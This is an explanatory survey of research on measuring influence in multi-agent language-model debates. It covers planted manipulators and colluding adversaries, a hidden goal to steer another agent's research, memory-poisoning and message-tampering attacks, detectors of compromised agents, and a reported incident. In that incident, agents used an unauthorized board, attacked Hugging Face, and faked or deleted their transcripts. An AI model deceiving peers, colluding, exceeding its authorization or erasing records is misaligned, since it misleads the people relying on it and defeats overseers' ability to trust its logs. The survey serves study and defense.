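Abedini and colleagues tested how well the rule describes real debates. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, debated common-sense questions and questions about choosing software tools for ten rounds. In each group, one agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. In every round, each agent stated a probability for every option, and the researchers fitted the rule's parameters to these probabilities.

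The fit, measured by R², ranged from 0.85 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. When the researchers fitted the rule to the debate up to round 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. They got better predictions by updating the parameters after each new round, which suggests that the weights shift somewhat during a debate.

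Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that just repeated each agent's opinion from round 7 might also have scored well on this test. The predicted rounds came from the same debates as the fitted ones, so the test can't show whether an agent's weights carry over to another question. The agents' instructions also specified how readily they should change their beliefs, in terms inspired by the Friedkin–Johnsen model, so they may have followed that model more closely than agents without such instructions would.

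A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the individual weights are right. If Agents 2 and 3 state the same probabilities in every round, we can recover only the sum of their weights from the record. We could give all the weight to Agent 2, all to Agent 3, or half to each, and the fit would be identical. With a rerun, we could remove one of them and check how the other agents' answers change. As the agents' probabilities converge, extra rounds also do little to separate their weights.

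Stubbornness and agreeableness are hard to separate for a similar reason. Given the same peers, an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 reaches the same final position as one with γ = 1/3 and α = 0. They differ only in how quickly they get there, so the evidence for telling them apart comes mostly from the first few rounds. The direction of influence can also be ambiguous. In Abedini and colleagues' formula, the weight *ij* is how much agent *i* listens to agent *j*, but their list of symbols defines it as *i*'s influence on *j*.

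### Confidence beyond the starting range

A weighted average can't exceed the largest number being averaged, so under either rule, no agent in the example could give B a probability above 0.80. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real debates often exceed this limit.

Three agents running the same model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases. Each agent read one other agent's answer and revised its own over five rounds. Ten cases, three models and three repetitions made 90 debates. In 77% of the debates between Llama-3.1-70B agents, some agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value. The figure was 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. This gap between models depends heavily on the threshold, since about 75% of each model's debates exceeded the starting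 range by at least 0.02.

To explain the rise, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden "anchor", an opinion that it never states but that keeps attracting it:

change in opinion = neighbor pull × (neighbor's opinion − own opinion) + anchor pull × (anchor − own opinion)

Suppose an agent gives the correct disease a probability of 0.40, its neighbor gives it 0.35, and the agent's anchor is 0.80. If the neighbor and the anchor each have a pull of 0.3, the neighbor lowers the agent's probability by 0.015 and the anchor raises it by 0.12. The agent's probability rises to about 0.51, higher than where either agent started.

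The researchers inferred the anchors and pulls from the recorded changes. They then fitted the model to two repetitions of a case and predicted the third. This is a harder test than predicting the last rounds of a debate after fitting its earlier rounds. Each cell in the table gives R² for the fitted debates, followed by R² for the held-out repetition.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
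|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.86 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.12 | 0.61 / −0.94 |

The anchor improved the fit for every model, as extra parameters nearly always do, but it improved predictions of a new debate only for Llama. For gpt-oss, the predictions were much worse than assuming the average change. The two averaging rules explained at most 13% of the variation in a new debate, so weights fitted to one of these debates predict the next one poorly, even with the same question and model.

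These scores are probably not comparable with Abedini and colleagues' much better scores for the same Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Pokharel and Dantu score the changes in opinion between rounds, whereas Abedini and colleagues appear to score the opinions themselves. If an agent moves from 0.70 to 0.72, a forecast of no change is within 0.02 of the new opinion but misses the entire change. On Pokharel and Dantu's measure, always forecasting no change would give an R² of zero at best.

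The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from the agents' answers. They did not find it inside the model. Estimates from a single debate are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for an agent's anchor pull included zero in 46% of cases for Llama and 87% for gpt-oss. The neighbor pull was clearly different from zero in 73% of Llama's debates and only about half of the others, so for many debates we can't tell whether reading the neighbor had any effect.

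Confidence can rise past the starting range without any anchor. In the four-option example, an independent peer's agreement raised an agent's confidence from 70% to 94%, whereas averaging 70% with 70% gives 70%. Agents may also become more confident after stating an answer, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Qian's debates. An anchor fitted to the record could reflect either effect. A large rise in confidence also doesn't mean that the debate is going well. The group's average opinion favored the correct disease at the end of 43% of Llama's debates, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

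### Influence or a shared tendency

All these models face an older problem in social science. People in the same group often behave alike, and influence is only one of the reasons. The economist Charles Manski distinguished three reasons in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). People may respond to what others in the group do, respond to what kind of people the others are, or simply have similar traits and circumstances.

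Manski used the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of inferring from a group's behavior whether its members influence each other. Similarly, someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which causes the other. Suppose a group's average behavior equals 0.5 times itself, through mutual influence, plus 0.2 times the group's average on some trait. The average behavior is then 0.4 times the average trait. It would be the same in a group with the same average trait and no mutual influence, if the trait had a direct effect of 0.4.

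A debate record avoids the strictest version of this problem because it shows the order of events. But the order doesn't help much in ruling out shared traits as the reason agents agree, and copies of one model share nearly all their traits. They may make the same mistake at slightly different times without influencing each other.

For example, suppose that copies of a model all start with answer A and never read one another's messages. Half the questions have a tempting wrong answer, B, and on those each agent that still holds A has a 50% chance of switching to B in any round. On the other questions the chance is 10%. Among cases where Agent 1 kept its answer in the first round, it switches in the second round 39% of the time if Agent 2 switched in the first, and 19% of the time if Agent 2 didn't. Agent 2 seems to double Agent 1's chance of switching, but it has no influence on Agent 1.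 The difference arises because a switch by Agent 2 makes it more likely that the question is one of the tempting ones.

Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas proved a general version of this point in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011). Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. If an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected to whom and how people behave, a friend's past behavior will help predict a person's future behavior even if neither influences the other. Controlling for the person's own past behavior doesn't remove the problem, because that behavior reveals the trait only partly. Shalizi and Thomas also showed that a stronger association in one direction than the other does not prove influence.

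Language-model agents don't choose their neighbors, but a researcher who puts three copies of one model in a debate makes the neighbors similar anyway. That similarity can produce a lot of agreement without any influence. In Batra and colleagues' 12-round control runs, agents that saw no peers still came to agree on more than a third of the questions they had initially disagreed on. A DeGroot model fitted to those runs would attribute much of this convergence to mutual influence. The anchor model at least allows an agent to move for reasons unrelated to its neighbor, though it may not separate that movement correctly from the neighbor's influence.

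If the program assigned neighbors at random and each agent read only some of the others, we can check whether agents moved more toward peers they had read than toward peers they hadn't. A tendency shared by all copies of a model should move agents toward both groups equally. The first exchange is best for this check, since later messages can relay the views of agents the receiver never read. When everyone reads everyone, the nearest substitute is a comparison with agents from another debate on the same question, who are equally similar but had no contact with the agents in this one. Both comparisons work less well when the agents run on different models, because two particular models may share a mistake that the others don't make.

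### Domination and imitation in transcripts

Researchers can also score a transcript without fitting a model of how opinions change. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, credit an agent with influence whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round. On multiple-choice questions, it gets credit when another agent adopts its previous answer. A language model rates the reasoning behind each move from 0 to 1, and better-reasoned moves count for more. From each agent's share of the total credit, the researchers calculate

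domination = 1 − (entropy of the shares / logarithm of the number of agents)

Entropy measures how evenly the credit is spread. The score is 0 when all agents have equal shares and 1 when a single agent has all the credit.

In the running three-agent example, Agents 2 and 3 each get half the credit for Agent 1's switch to B, and the domination score is 0.37. The score would be the same if Agent 1 had followed only Agent 2's argument, or if it would have switched without reading either agent.

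Imitation is harder to score. Pitre and colleagues look for a sudden collapse of disagreement by comparing the largest drop in a single round with the total drop over the debate. If the spread of opinions falls by 1.0 in total and by 0.9 in one round, the debate gets a balance score of at most 0.1. Such a collapse may mean that the agents copied one another, but a single decisive argument would also produce it.

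The scores worsened when the researchers deliberately caused bad behavior. Instructing one GPT-4o agent to dominate worsened the domination measure by 83%, and forcing early agreement lowered the balance score by 76%. When agents agreed without evidence, a score for well-reasoned changes of position fell by 64%. Each intervention also shifted the other scores, usually by less.

Pitre and colleagues then asked people to compare pairs of debates about city planning and politics. The average of the four process scores matched the raters' preference 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a language model judge. However, the raters were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are largely what the scores measure. Their agreement suggests that the scores summarize how a debate looks to a reader, but the raters couldn't see what would have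 happened without a given message.

On questions with known answers, debates with a high average process score had better results. When the first majority was wrong, high-scoring debates reached the correct answer 74% of the time and low-scoring ones 40%. Part of this gap may result from how the score is defined, since a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless some agents change their answers, and well-reasoned changes raise the score. Uneven influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer. Pitre and colleagues therefore designed the measures for discussions in which every participant should have an equal say.

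### Language models as judges of a log

Another option is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent and which step made the group fail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because one agent's mistake can pass through many later exchanges, which may make its origin hard to find.

Many studies test such judges on Who&When, a collection of 184 logs from teams of agents that failed at web searches and reasoning tasks. Each log has a label for the decisive error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have reversed the failure. If no single correction was enough, it is the step whose correction would have helped most. The judge has to apply this counterfactual definition by reading the log.

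The table shows how often judges named the right step, averaged over six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The short logs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 52.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Examine one step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Best earlier method tested | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

A random guess would be right about 11% of the time on a nine-step log and 2% on a 52-step log, so reading a long log all at once was barely better than guessing. The best result on long logs was 24.1%, from GPT-5 with DCFA.

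Judges are better at naming the responsible agent than the responsible step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps with every method it compares. One reason is that an agent may speak many times. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a judge that picks the wrong one of an agent's messages still gets the agent right. Naming the agent may be enough to decide which one to repair, but it doesn't identify the message that influenced a particular receiver.

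DCFA estimates the result of a rerun without performing one. For pairs of steps, a language model judges whether the later step would have happened without the earlier one, and whether the earlier one was enough to produce it. Necessity and sufficiency tests answer the same questions by experiment. In a second stage, a model proposes corrected versions of some steps and predicts how the task would then have ended. This stage raised average accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7% but increased the time per log from 32 seconds to 300. The small gain is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that models are unreliable at predicting how a team would do without one of its members. DCFA also uses the correct answer to the task, which isn't available for an opinion debate.

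Newer models may be better judges. GPT-6 Astra was very good at finding Chidichimo's planted messages, but not at predicting whether the agent would break the rule.

### A record of 70,000 messages

Records from deployed systems can be far larger than any of these logs. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an AI safety research organization, and a contractor from Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

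An influence graph for 1,200 agents could have more than 1.4 million arrows, and the record was 140 times as long as the longest conversations in Chidichimo's tests. The investigators could still establish some specific links. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they identified the agent that had set up the main board. They also estimated that another agent, a coordinator, had issued about 10% of all assignments posted during its active periods. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others, and in a sample of 30 agents' records, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. If the sample was random, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

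An assignment is better evidence of a connection than two agents arriving at the same opinion, because the receiver's later work can match the details of the request. Such matches show how tasks spread through the group, but not how many of the nine agents would have done similar work without the coordinator, since many others on the board were pursuing the same goals.

The investigators also had reason to doubt parts of the record. The agents had found ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. If an agent deletes a message after others have read it, any method that relies on the surviving text will attribute the deleted message's effects to another message or to the receivers.

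## Debates with a planted manipulator

METR's investigators had to work out from the surviving messages which agents had led the others. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by planting one or more manipulators, which are secretly told to defend a wrong answer while the other agents try to answer correctly. The experimenters then know who is trying to mislead the group and toward which answer.

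Researchers can run the same questions with and without the manipulator to see how much it changes the group's result. They can also count the honest agents that switch to the manipulator's answer. This helps them check influence graphs, since a graph should show an arrow from the manipulator to any agent it misled. The manipulator may fail, though, and if no agent believed it, a graph with no arrows from it is correct.

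### One adversary among three

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, placed one adversary in groups of three agents. The agents had two rounds of exchange and then decided by majority vote. The researchers tested five models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The adversary lowered the group's final accuracy by 10 to almost 40 percentage points compared with a group of honest agents.

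A loss of that size does not require any persuasion, because the adversary also takes the place of an honest voter. Suppose each honest agent independently picks the correct one of four options 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the group breaks ties at random. A vote among three honest agents is right about 83% of the time. If one of them always votes for the same wrong option, the figure falls to 58%, even if the other two ignore it completely. (If the two honest agents always agreed with each other, the adversary's vote would make no difference.)

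The change between the first and last rounds is a better sign of persuasion, because the first round already includes the adversary's vote. The table shows the published changes in percentage points, averaged over the four sets of questions. The last column is the change in the share of honest agents that give the adversary's answer.

| Model | Accuracy of the vote | Honest agents agreeing with the adversary |
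|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24 | +36 |
| Llama 3 8B | −19 | +39 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13 | +24 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11 | +19 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −8 |

In four of the five models, many honest agents moved toward the adversary's answer. The experiment had no run in which agents reconsidered alone, but reconsidering alone would be unlikely to move so many of them to one particular wrong answer. As in other live debates, some of the movement may come from seeing the answer asserted, regardless of who asserts it.

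GPT-4o agents moved slightly away from the adversary's answer. Their groups were still less accurate than groups with no adversary, so most of that loss probably came from having one fewer honest vote.

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report that a single persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40%, nearly the same range. Consensus on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. That rise comes closer to measuring persuasion than the loss of accuracy does, though the adversary is itself a guaranteed supporter of a wrong answer. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect the group in either study.

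### Outvoted without being persuaded

Suppose A is the correct answer in the three-agent debate, and Agents 2 and 3 are both manipulators who vote for B. The group chooses B by two votes to one even if Agent 1 never changes its answer. In that case, an influence graph would correctly show no arrow into Agent 1, although the manipulators decided the outcome. The manipulators' effect on the group's decision and their influence on each honest agent therefore need separate measures.

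In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered factual questions using a collection of documents, read one another's responses and revised their own once. An orchestrator, which was a separate language model call, then read the revised responses and chose the final answer. The researchers made one, two or three of the agents malicious. In some runs the malicious agents colluded on one wrong answer, and in others each chose its own wrong answer.

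The group measure is the share of tasks the group got wrong with a manipulator present, out of those it answered correctly when all its agents were honest. The individual measure is the share of honest agents that switched to a wrong answer, out of those that were correct before the exchange. The table gives both as percentages.

| Malicious agents, of five | Colluding: group answers lost | Colluding: honest agents switching | Independent: group answers lost | Independent: honest agents switching |
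|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81 | 2.14 | 7.55 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 16.98 | 0.75 | 11.32 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 28.30 | 3.26 | 11.32 | 0.00 |

With three colluders, the group lost 28.30% of its correct answers, but only 3.26% of the initially correct honest agents switched. These percentages appear to be 15 of 53 tasks and 3 of 92 agents. If so, the three switches can account for at most three of the 15 lost tasks. With three independent malicious agents, the group lost about six correct answers, and no initially correct honest agent switched.

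The numbers are small, and 95% intervals for the two main rates run from about 18% to 42% and from 1% to 9%. The first row also shows the uncertainty. A single malicious agent has nobody to collude with, yet the group lost twice as many answers in the colluding version as in the independent one. This difference of about four tasks must come from chance or from other differences between the two versions.

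Chance alone doesn't explain the 28.30%. When Liu and colleagues gave the three malicious agents goals unrelated to the answer, the group lost only 1.89% to 3.77% of its correct answers (one or two tasks).

Outvoting is one way a group can lose a correct answer without any agent being persuaded. The group may also have been right in the honest run because of agents that were later made malicious. If the remaining two were wrong from the start, the group lost the correct answer because the agents that had given it stopped doing so.

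### Agents that lose confidence

An honest agent can also be influenced without adopting the wrong answer. In one debate, the question was which film ranks first in an all-time box-office table, and the reference answer was *Avatar*. Three colluders said *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents first answered *Avatar*, but after reading the colluders' responses they searched the documents again and changed their answers to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous". The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the three colluders' agreement.

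In another run of the same question, the three malicious agents began with different answers but all ended on *Titanic*. The honest agents kept *Avatar*, and one cited evidence for it. The orchestrator chose *Avatar*, even though the malicious agents had agreed on a wrong film, as they had in the first run. The honest agents' loss of confidence may explain why the orchestrator chose differently in the first run, but one run of each kind can't establish that.

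The meaning of the 3.26% depends on whether "inconclusive" counts as a wrong answer. If it does, this one task supplies two of the roughly three switches in the whole colluding test. If it doesn't, the figure leaves out agents that stopped defending a correct answer. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* avoids this problem in its tests of a team leader with a misleading advisor. It counts separately the runs in which the leader accepts the wrong answer, rejects it or makes no decision. In a debate, measuring the probability each honest agent assigns to the correct answer would also reveal a loss of confidence.

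### Why so few agents switched

MADBench reports a low switching rate, while Amayuelas and colleagues found large shifts toward the adversary. Much of this difference disappears when we compare the same model. GPT-4o agents moved away from the adversary in their 2024 experiment too, and the large shifts toward it came from GPT-3.5 and three small open-weight models.

Groups did better still with newer models. With three colluders, groups lost 6.90% of their correct answers when every agent and the orchestrator ran on GPT-5, and 3.28% when they ran on GPT-6 Astra. We can't tell which part of the system caused the improvement. The honest agents may have argued better, the orchestrator may have judged better, or the colluders, which also ran on the new model, may have tried to mislead less often or done so less effectively.

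The number of rounds seems to matter less. Groups facing three colluders lost 28.30% of their correct answers with one round of exchange, 26.92% with two and 33.33% with three. These figures are for whole groups, while the switching rates for individual agents come from debates with a single exchange. Honest agents could still have given way in later rounds, as they more often did in the second round of Wynn and colleagues' debates.

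The rule for choosing the final answer makes a much larger difference. Under a simple majority vote, three colluders out of five would win every time, and the group would lose all of its correct answers instead of 28.30%. The honest agents' switching rate would still be 3.26%, because they finish revising before the vote, so the group's losses can change greatly without any change in how much its members influence each other.

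The studies also divide by different totals. Amayuelas and colleagues report lost accuracy over all questions, while the 28.30% is a share of only the questions that the honest group answered correctly. Fifteen lost answers out of 100 tasks lower overall accuracy by at most 15 points, which is near the bottom of the 2024 range.

The choice of questions matters even more for individual agents. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents often abandoned correct answers on questions that had divided copies of the model. In their test that wasn't limited to such questions, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in only 5.1% of cases when three peers were wrong and one was correct. An honest agent facing three colluders and one honest peer is in a similar position, and the 3.26% is close to that rate.

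The honest agents in MADBench could consult documents, which may have helped them keep a correct answer. Nobody ran the same questions without the documents, so we don't know how much they helped, if at all.

### An agent that decides after consulting others

Few honest agents switched, so the colluders succeeded mainly by influencing the orchestrator. An influence graph of such a system therefore needs a node for the orchestrator, with an arrow from each agent whose response it reads.

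*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* isolates this role. A representative agent reads the answers of five peers, each with a short reason, and makes the final decision. Zero to five of the peers are adversaries that all argue for the same wrong option, and the rest try to answer correctly. The table shows the representative's accuracy as a percentage. All the adversaries ran on GPT-4o. The reading questions test for social bias, and their text states the correct answer.

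| Adversaries, of five peers | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-4o, reading questions | o4-mini, reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 41.2 | 79.2 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 59.7 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 51.6 | 71.7 |

On the reading questions, one or two adversaries did little harm, but three reduced accuracy sharply. The reasoning model o4-mini resisted better than GPT-4o on these questions, but not on similar ones where the text left the answer open and "unknown" was correct. There, three adversaries reduced o4-mini's accuracy to 66.8% and GPT-4o's to 88.2%.

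Each added adversary replaces an honest peer, so the rows combine the harm done by adversaries with the loss of honest help. Accuracy without peers helps separate the two. GPT-4o alone got 46.8% of the science questions right. Five honest peers raised this by 7 points, and five adversaries lowered it by 27. Ignoring variation between runs, GPT-4o with five adversaries must therefore have lost at least 58% of the answers it would have got right alone.

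That is far above 3.26% for the same model, but the representative was in a weaker position than an honest debater. With five adversaries, it had no ally. It had also not given an answer of its own, and models in other experiments held on to answers they had already stated. Its prompt also asked it to choose based on the other agents' responses, without explaining its choice, so it was partly following instructions when it followed the majority. Even so, it did better than a vote would have. Three adversaries out of five would win every vote, but GPT-4o still answered 41.2% of the science questions correctly.

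The representative gives no first answer, so we can't count how often it changes its answer. Its accuracy shows how much the peers changed its results overall, but not which decisions they changed.

The researchers also varied which model the adversaries ran on. The representative had no information about which models its peers ran on, so any effect had to come from what they wrote. The table gives the representative's percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro with three adversaries.

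| Adversaries' model | Qwen2.5-7B as representative | Qwen2.5-14B as representative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.6 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o | 25.2 | 35.1 |

For both representatives, the larger Qwen model was a more damaging adversary than either the smaller one or GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. The researchers suggest that a model finds arguments from its own family more persuasive, perhaps because the writing is closer to its own. If so, an adversary's influence depends partly on which model it is trying to persuade, and a single persuasiveness score for each model would be misleading.

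A single adversary had more influence when it wrote more. As its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bias questions fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions whose text gave the answer, but barely fell on the ambiguous ones. The researchers attribute this to the weight people give to whoever talks most. But a longer argument also contains more claims, and those claims may persuade the model. Testing the effect of length alone would require long and short arguments with the same content.

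### Two agents and no vote

With only two agents, a manipulator can't outvote its partner, so it has to change what its partner does. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two such cases between peers, each time comparing an agent instructed to influence its partner with the same agent without that instruction.

In the first case, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Agent 1 got its user's preferred slot in 2.7% of runs when told to negotiate fairly, 36.3% when told to persuade, 53.5% when told to coerce and 69.7% when told to deceive.

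Despite these gains, many negotiations ended with no meeting: 34.9% under persuasion, 44.7% under coercion and 13.4% under deception. The coercion runs allowed fewer turns, which may have raised their figure. Smith and colleagues scored each run 1 for the preferred slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no deal. Deception raised the average score by 0.29, while persuasion left it almost unchanged.

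The published figures imply that at least three quarters of the fair negotiations ended in an acceptable compromise. Persuasion replaced many of these compromises with a win or no deal, so it had a large effect on the other agent that the average does not show. The result also depended on which model the other agent was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often offered a compromise that the persuading agent turned down, and persuasion lowered the score in five of its six pairings.

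In the second case, two agents worked on AI safety research and shared a forum, a leaderboard and files. One agent had a hidden goal of steering the other toward an unproductive line of work. A language model read the targeted agent's full session and the forum, and rated from 0 to 1 how far that agent's research had moved in the intended direction. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as a change of direction.

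The hidden goal raised the rate of such changes by 21.36 percentage points compared with matched runs without it. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of 23 pairs of models and exceeded 62 points when the influencer and its target were both Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several other models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had little or no detectable effect as influencers.

The rating may be somewhat biased because the model that produced it could also read the first agent's posts in favor of the new direction. The comparison measures the effect of the whole hidden instruction, not of any one post.

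## Can an influence graph tell manipulation from correction?

Experimenters who plant a manipulator know which agent is trying to mislead the others. In an ordinary debate nobody knows this in advance, so it would be useful if the influence graph revealed it. Two invented debates show why the graph's arrows alone can't identify a manipulator.

In both debates, three agents use a shared archive to find out when a bridge opened. Agent 1 first answers A (1931), and Agents 2 and 3 answer B (1937). After reading their messages, Agent 1 switches to B. Researchers then rerun Agent 1 many times, with and without each message.

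| | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's probability of B without Agent 2's message | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same with Agent 2's message | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Arrow from Agent 2 to Agent 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Arrow from Agent 3 to Agent 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2's evidence | A line from the archive | A line it invented to mislead Agent 1 |
| Correct answer | B | A |

Agent 2 corrected Agent 1 in the first debate and manipulated it in the second, yet the graphs are identical. More reruns wouldn't help tell the two cases apart, because the weights are already accurate. They measure how far Agent 1 moved, and a good argument can move an agent as far as a lie can. Chidichimo's deletions in Among Us, for example, disrupted correct votes nearly as much as wrong ones. A graph can also fail to show a manipulator that outvotes the honest agents without persuading any of them.

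### Detectors that use the communication graph

A larger graph covering several rounds may contain more clues. A manipulator defends one answer whatever it reads, so it should have strong outgoing arrows and weak incoming ones, but an honest agent that knows the answer should show the same pattern.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step detector trained to find compromised agents in groups. Some of these agents had instructions to spread misinformation, while others had false entries in their memory or received harmful instructions through their tools.

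1. After each round, it builds a graph with a point for each agent and a link for each channel between agents.
2. A text-embedding model turns the messages at each point and along each link into lists of numbers.
3. A graph neural network, which updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbors, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. The program cuts the outgoing links of the suspicious agents before the next round.

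The detector's accuracy was above 75% in most tests with poisoned memories and above 80% in a system whose agents played different roles. If accuracy here means the share of all agents classified correctly, these figures should be compared with the accuracy of labeling every agent honest, which would be 62.5% with three attackers among eight agents.

Cutting links limited the damage. Without the detector, the share of GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain giving wrong or malicious answers to common-sense questions rose from 29.1% to 45.9% over three rounds. With the detector, the share after three rounds was 27.5%, close to the starting level, so on this measure cutting every link might have worked about as well.

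Because this detector reads the messages as well as the links, its success doesn't show that the pattern of communication is enough on its own. A later system, *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also embeds the text of messages, and simulates how each incoming message would spread through the group before any agent acts on it. The paper reports an F1 score of 98.7% for finding dangerous messages. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are dangerous with the share of dangerous messages that are flagged. Without the simulation, the score was still 96.0%, so most of the detector's success didn't depend on that use of the graph.

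Shi and colleagues also tested an attack that alters an honest agent's message on its way to the receiver. An influence graph of such a debate would show an arrow of harmful influence from the honest sender, and the attacker would not appear in it.

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal states instead of a graph. They average these states over normal runs, then flag any agent whose state is too far from the average. Their F1 score was 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when each agent worked at its own pace, compared with 0.72 and 0.38 for graph-based detectors. The abstract gives these figures for stealthy attacks, but the introduction gives them for a range of attacks and reports slightly higher scores for stealthy ones. The method requires access to the model's internals, and an unusual internal state does not prove bad intent.

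*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), another successor, distinguishes attackers from the honest agents they mislead. It calls an honest agent "infected" if its response was sound at first and later matches what the attacker wanted. Infected agents can pass on an error after the attacker has gone, so the program replaces attackers and also repairs the responses of infected agents, without replacing them. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of memory attacks after three rounds was 38.3% with no defense, 18.0% with G-Safeguard and 6.1% with INFA-Guard.

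This detector combines message text with the assumption that an infected agent has an attacker or another infected agent nearby. When an apparently infected agent has no suspicious neighbor, the detector relabels either that agent as honest or some of its neighbors as attackers or infected. An agent that went wrong on its own could therefore cause honest peers to be mislabeled. The definition of infection doesn't exclude such agents, and no-peer controls show that they can be common.

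These detectors can be useful against an attack. They learn from labels for compromised agents, dangerous messages or normal behavior, but none of these labels identifies honest agents that persuade others. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a detector could tell the two bridge debates apart.

### Adding correctness and counting opportunities

With an answer key, we can color each arrow by whether it moved the receiver toward or away from the correct answer. This separates the two bridge debates. Over many debates, though, the number of arrows of each color depends on how many chances a sender had to help or harm.

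Suppose a sender causes 4 harmful flips (C→W) among 40 correct receivers that read a wrong answer from it, and 6 beneficial flips (W→C) among 8 wrong receivers that read a correct answer from it. Another sender causes the same number of each kind of flip, but its 4 harmful flips come from 8 such receivers and its 6 beneficial flips from 40.

| | First sender | Second sender |
|---|---|---|
| C→W flips / correct receivers | 4/40 (10%) | 4/8 (50%) |
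| W→C flips / wrong receivers | 6/8 (75%) | 6/40 (15%) |
| C→W flips / all these flips | 4/10 (40%) | 4/10 (40%) |

Receivers rarely followed the first sender into an error and usually accepted its corrections, but the second sender misled half of the correct receivers it could have misled. The counts make the two senders look equally helpful. A rate based on only eight opportunities is also very uncertain. For 6 out of 8, the 95% interval is about 35% to 97%.

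The last row uses the denominator in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), which defines harmful revision as the share of honest agents' changes that move away from the correct answer. This measures how often changes were harmful, but not how likely a correct agent was to be misled.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) show that opportunities make a large difference in real debates. They gave one of three agents a false passage relevant to the question. No agent was told to deceive, and the misinformed agent was not warned that its passage might be false. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged likely to mislead.

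Across three models and three sets of questions, the other agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer between 0.17 and 0.53 times per debate. They switched to an uninformed peer's answer only 0.03 to 0.15 times. A graph based on these counts would make the misinformed agent look unusually persuasive. In fact, it disagreed with a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. Once there was a disagreement, receivers adopted its answer no more often than they adopted an uninformed dissenter's. (An uninformed dissenter was usually correct, which partly explains why its answer did at least as well.)

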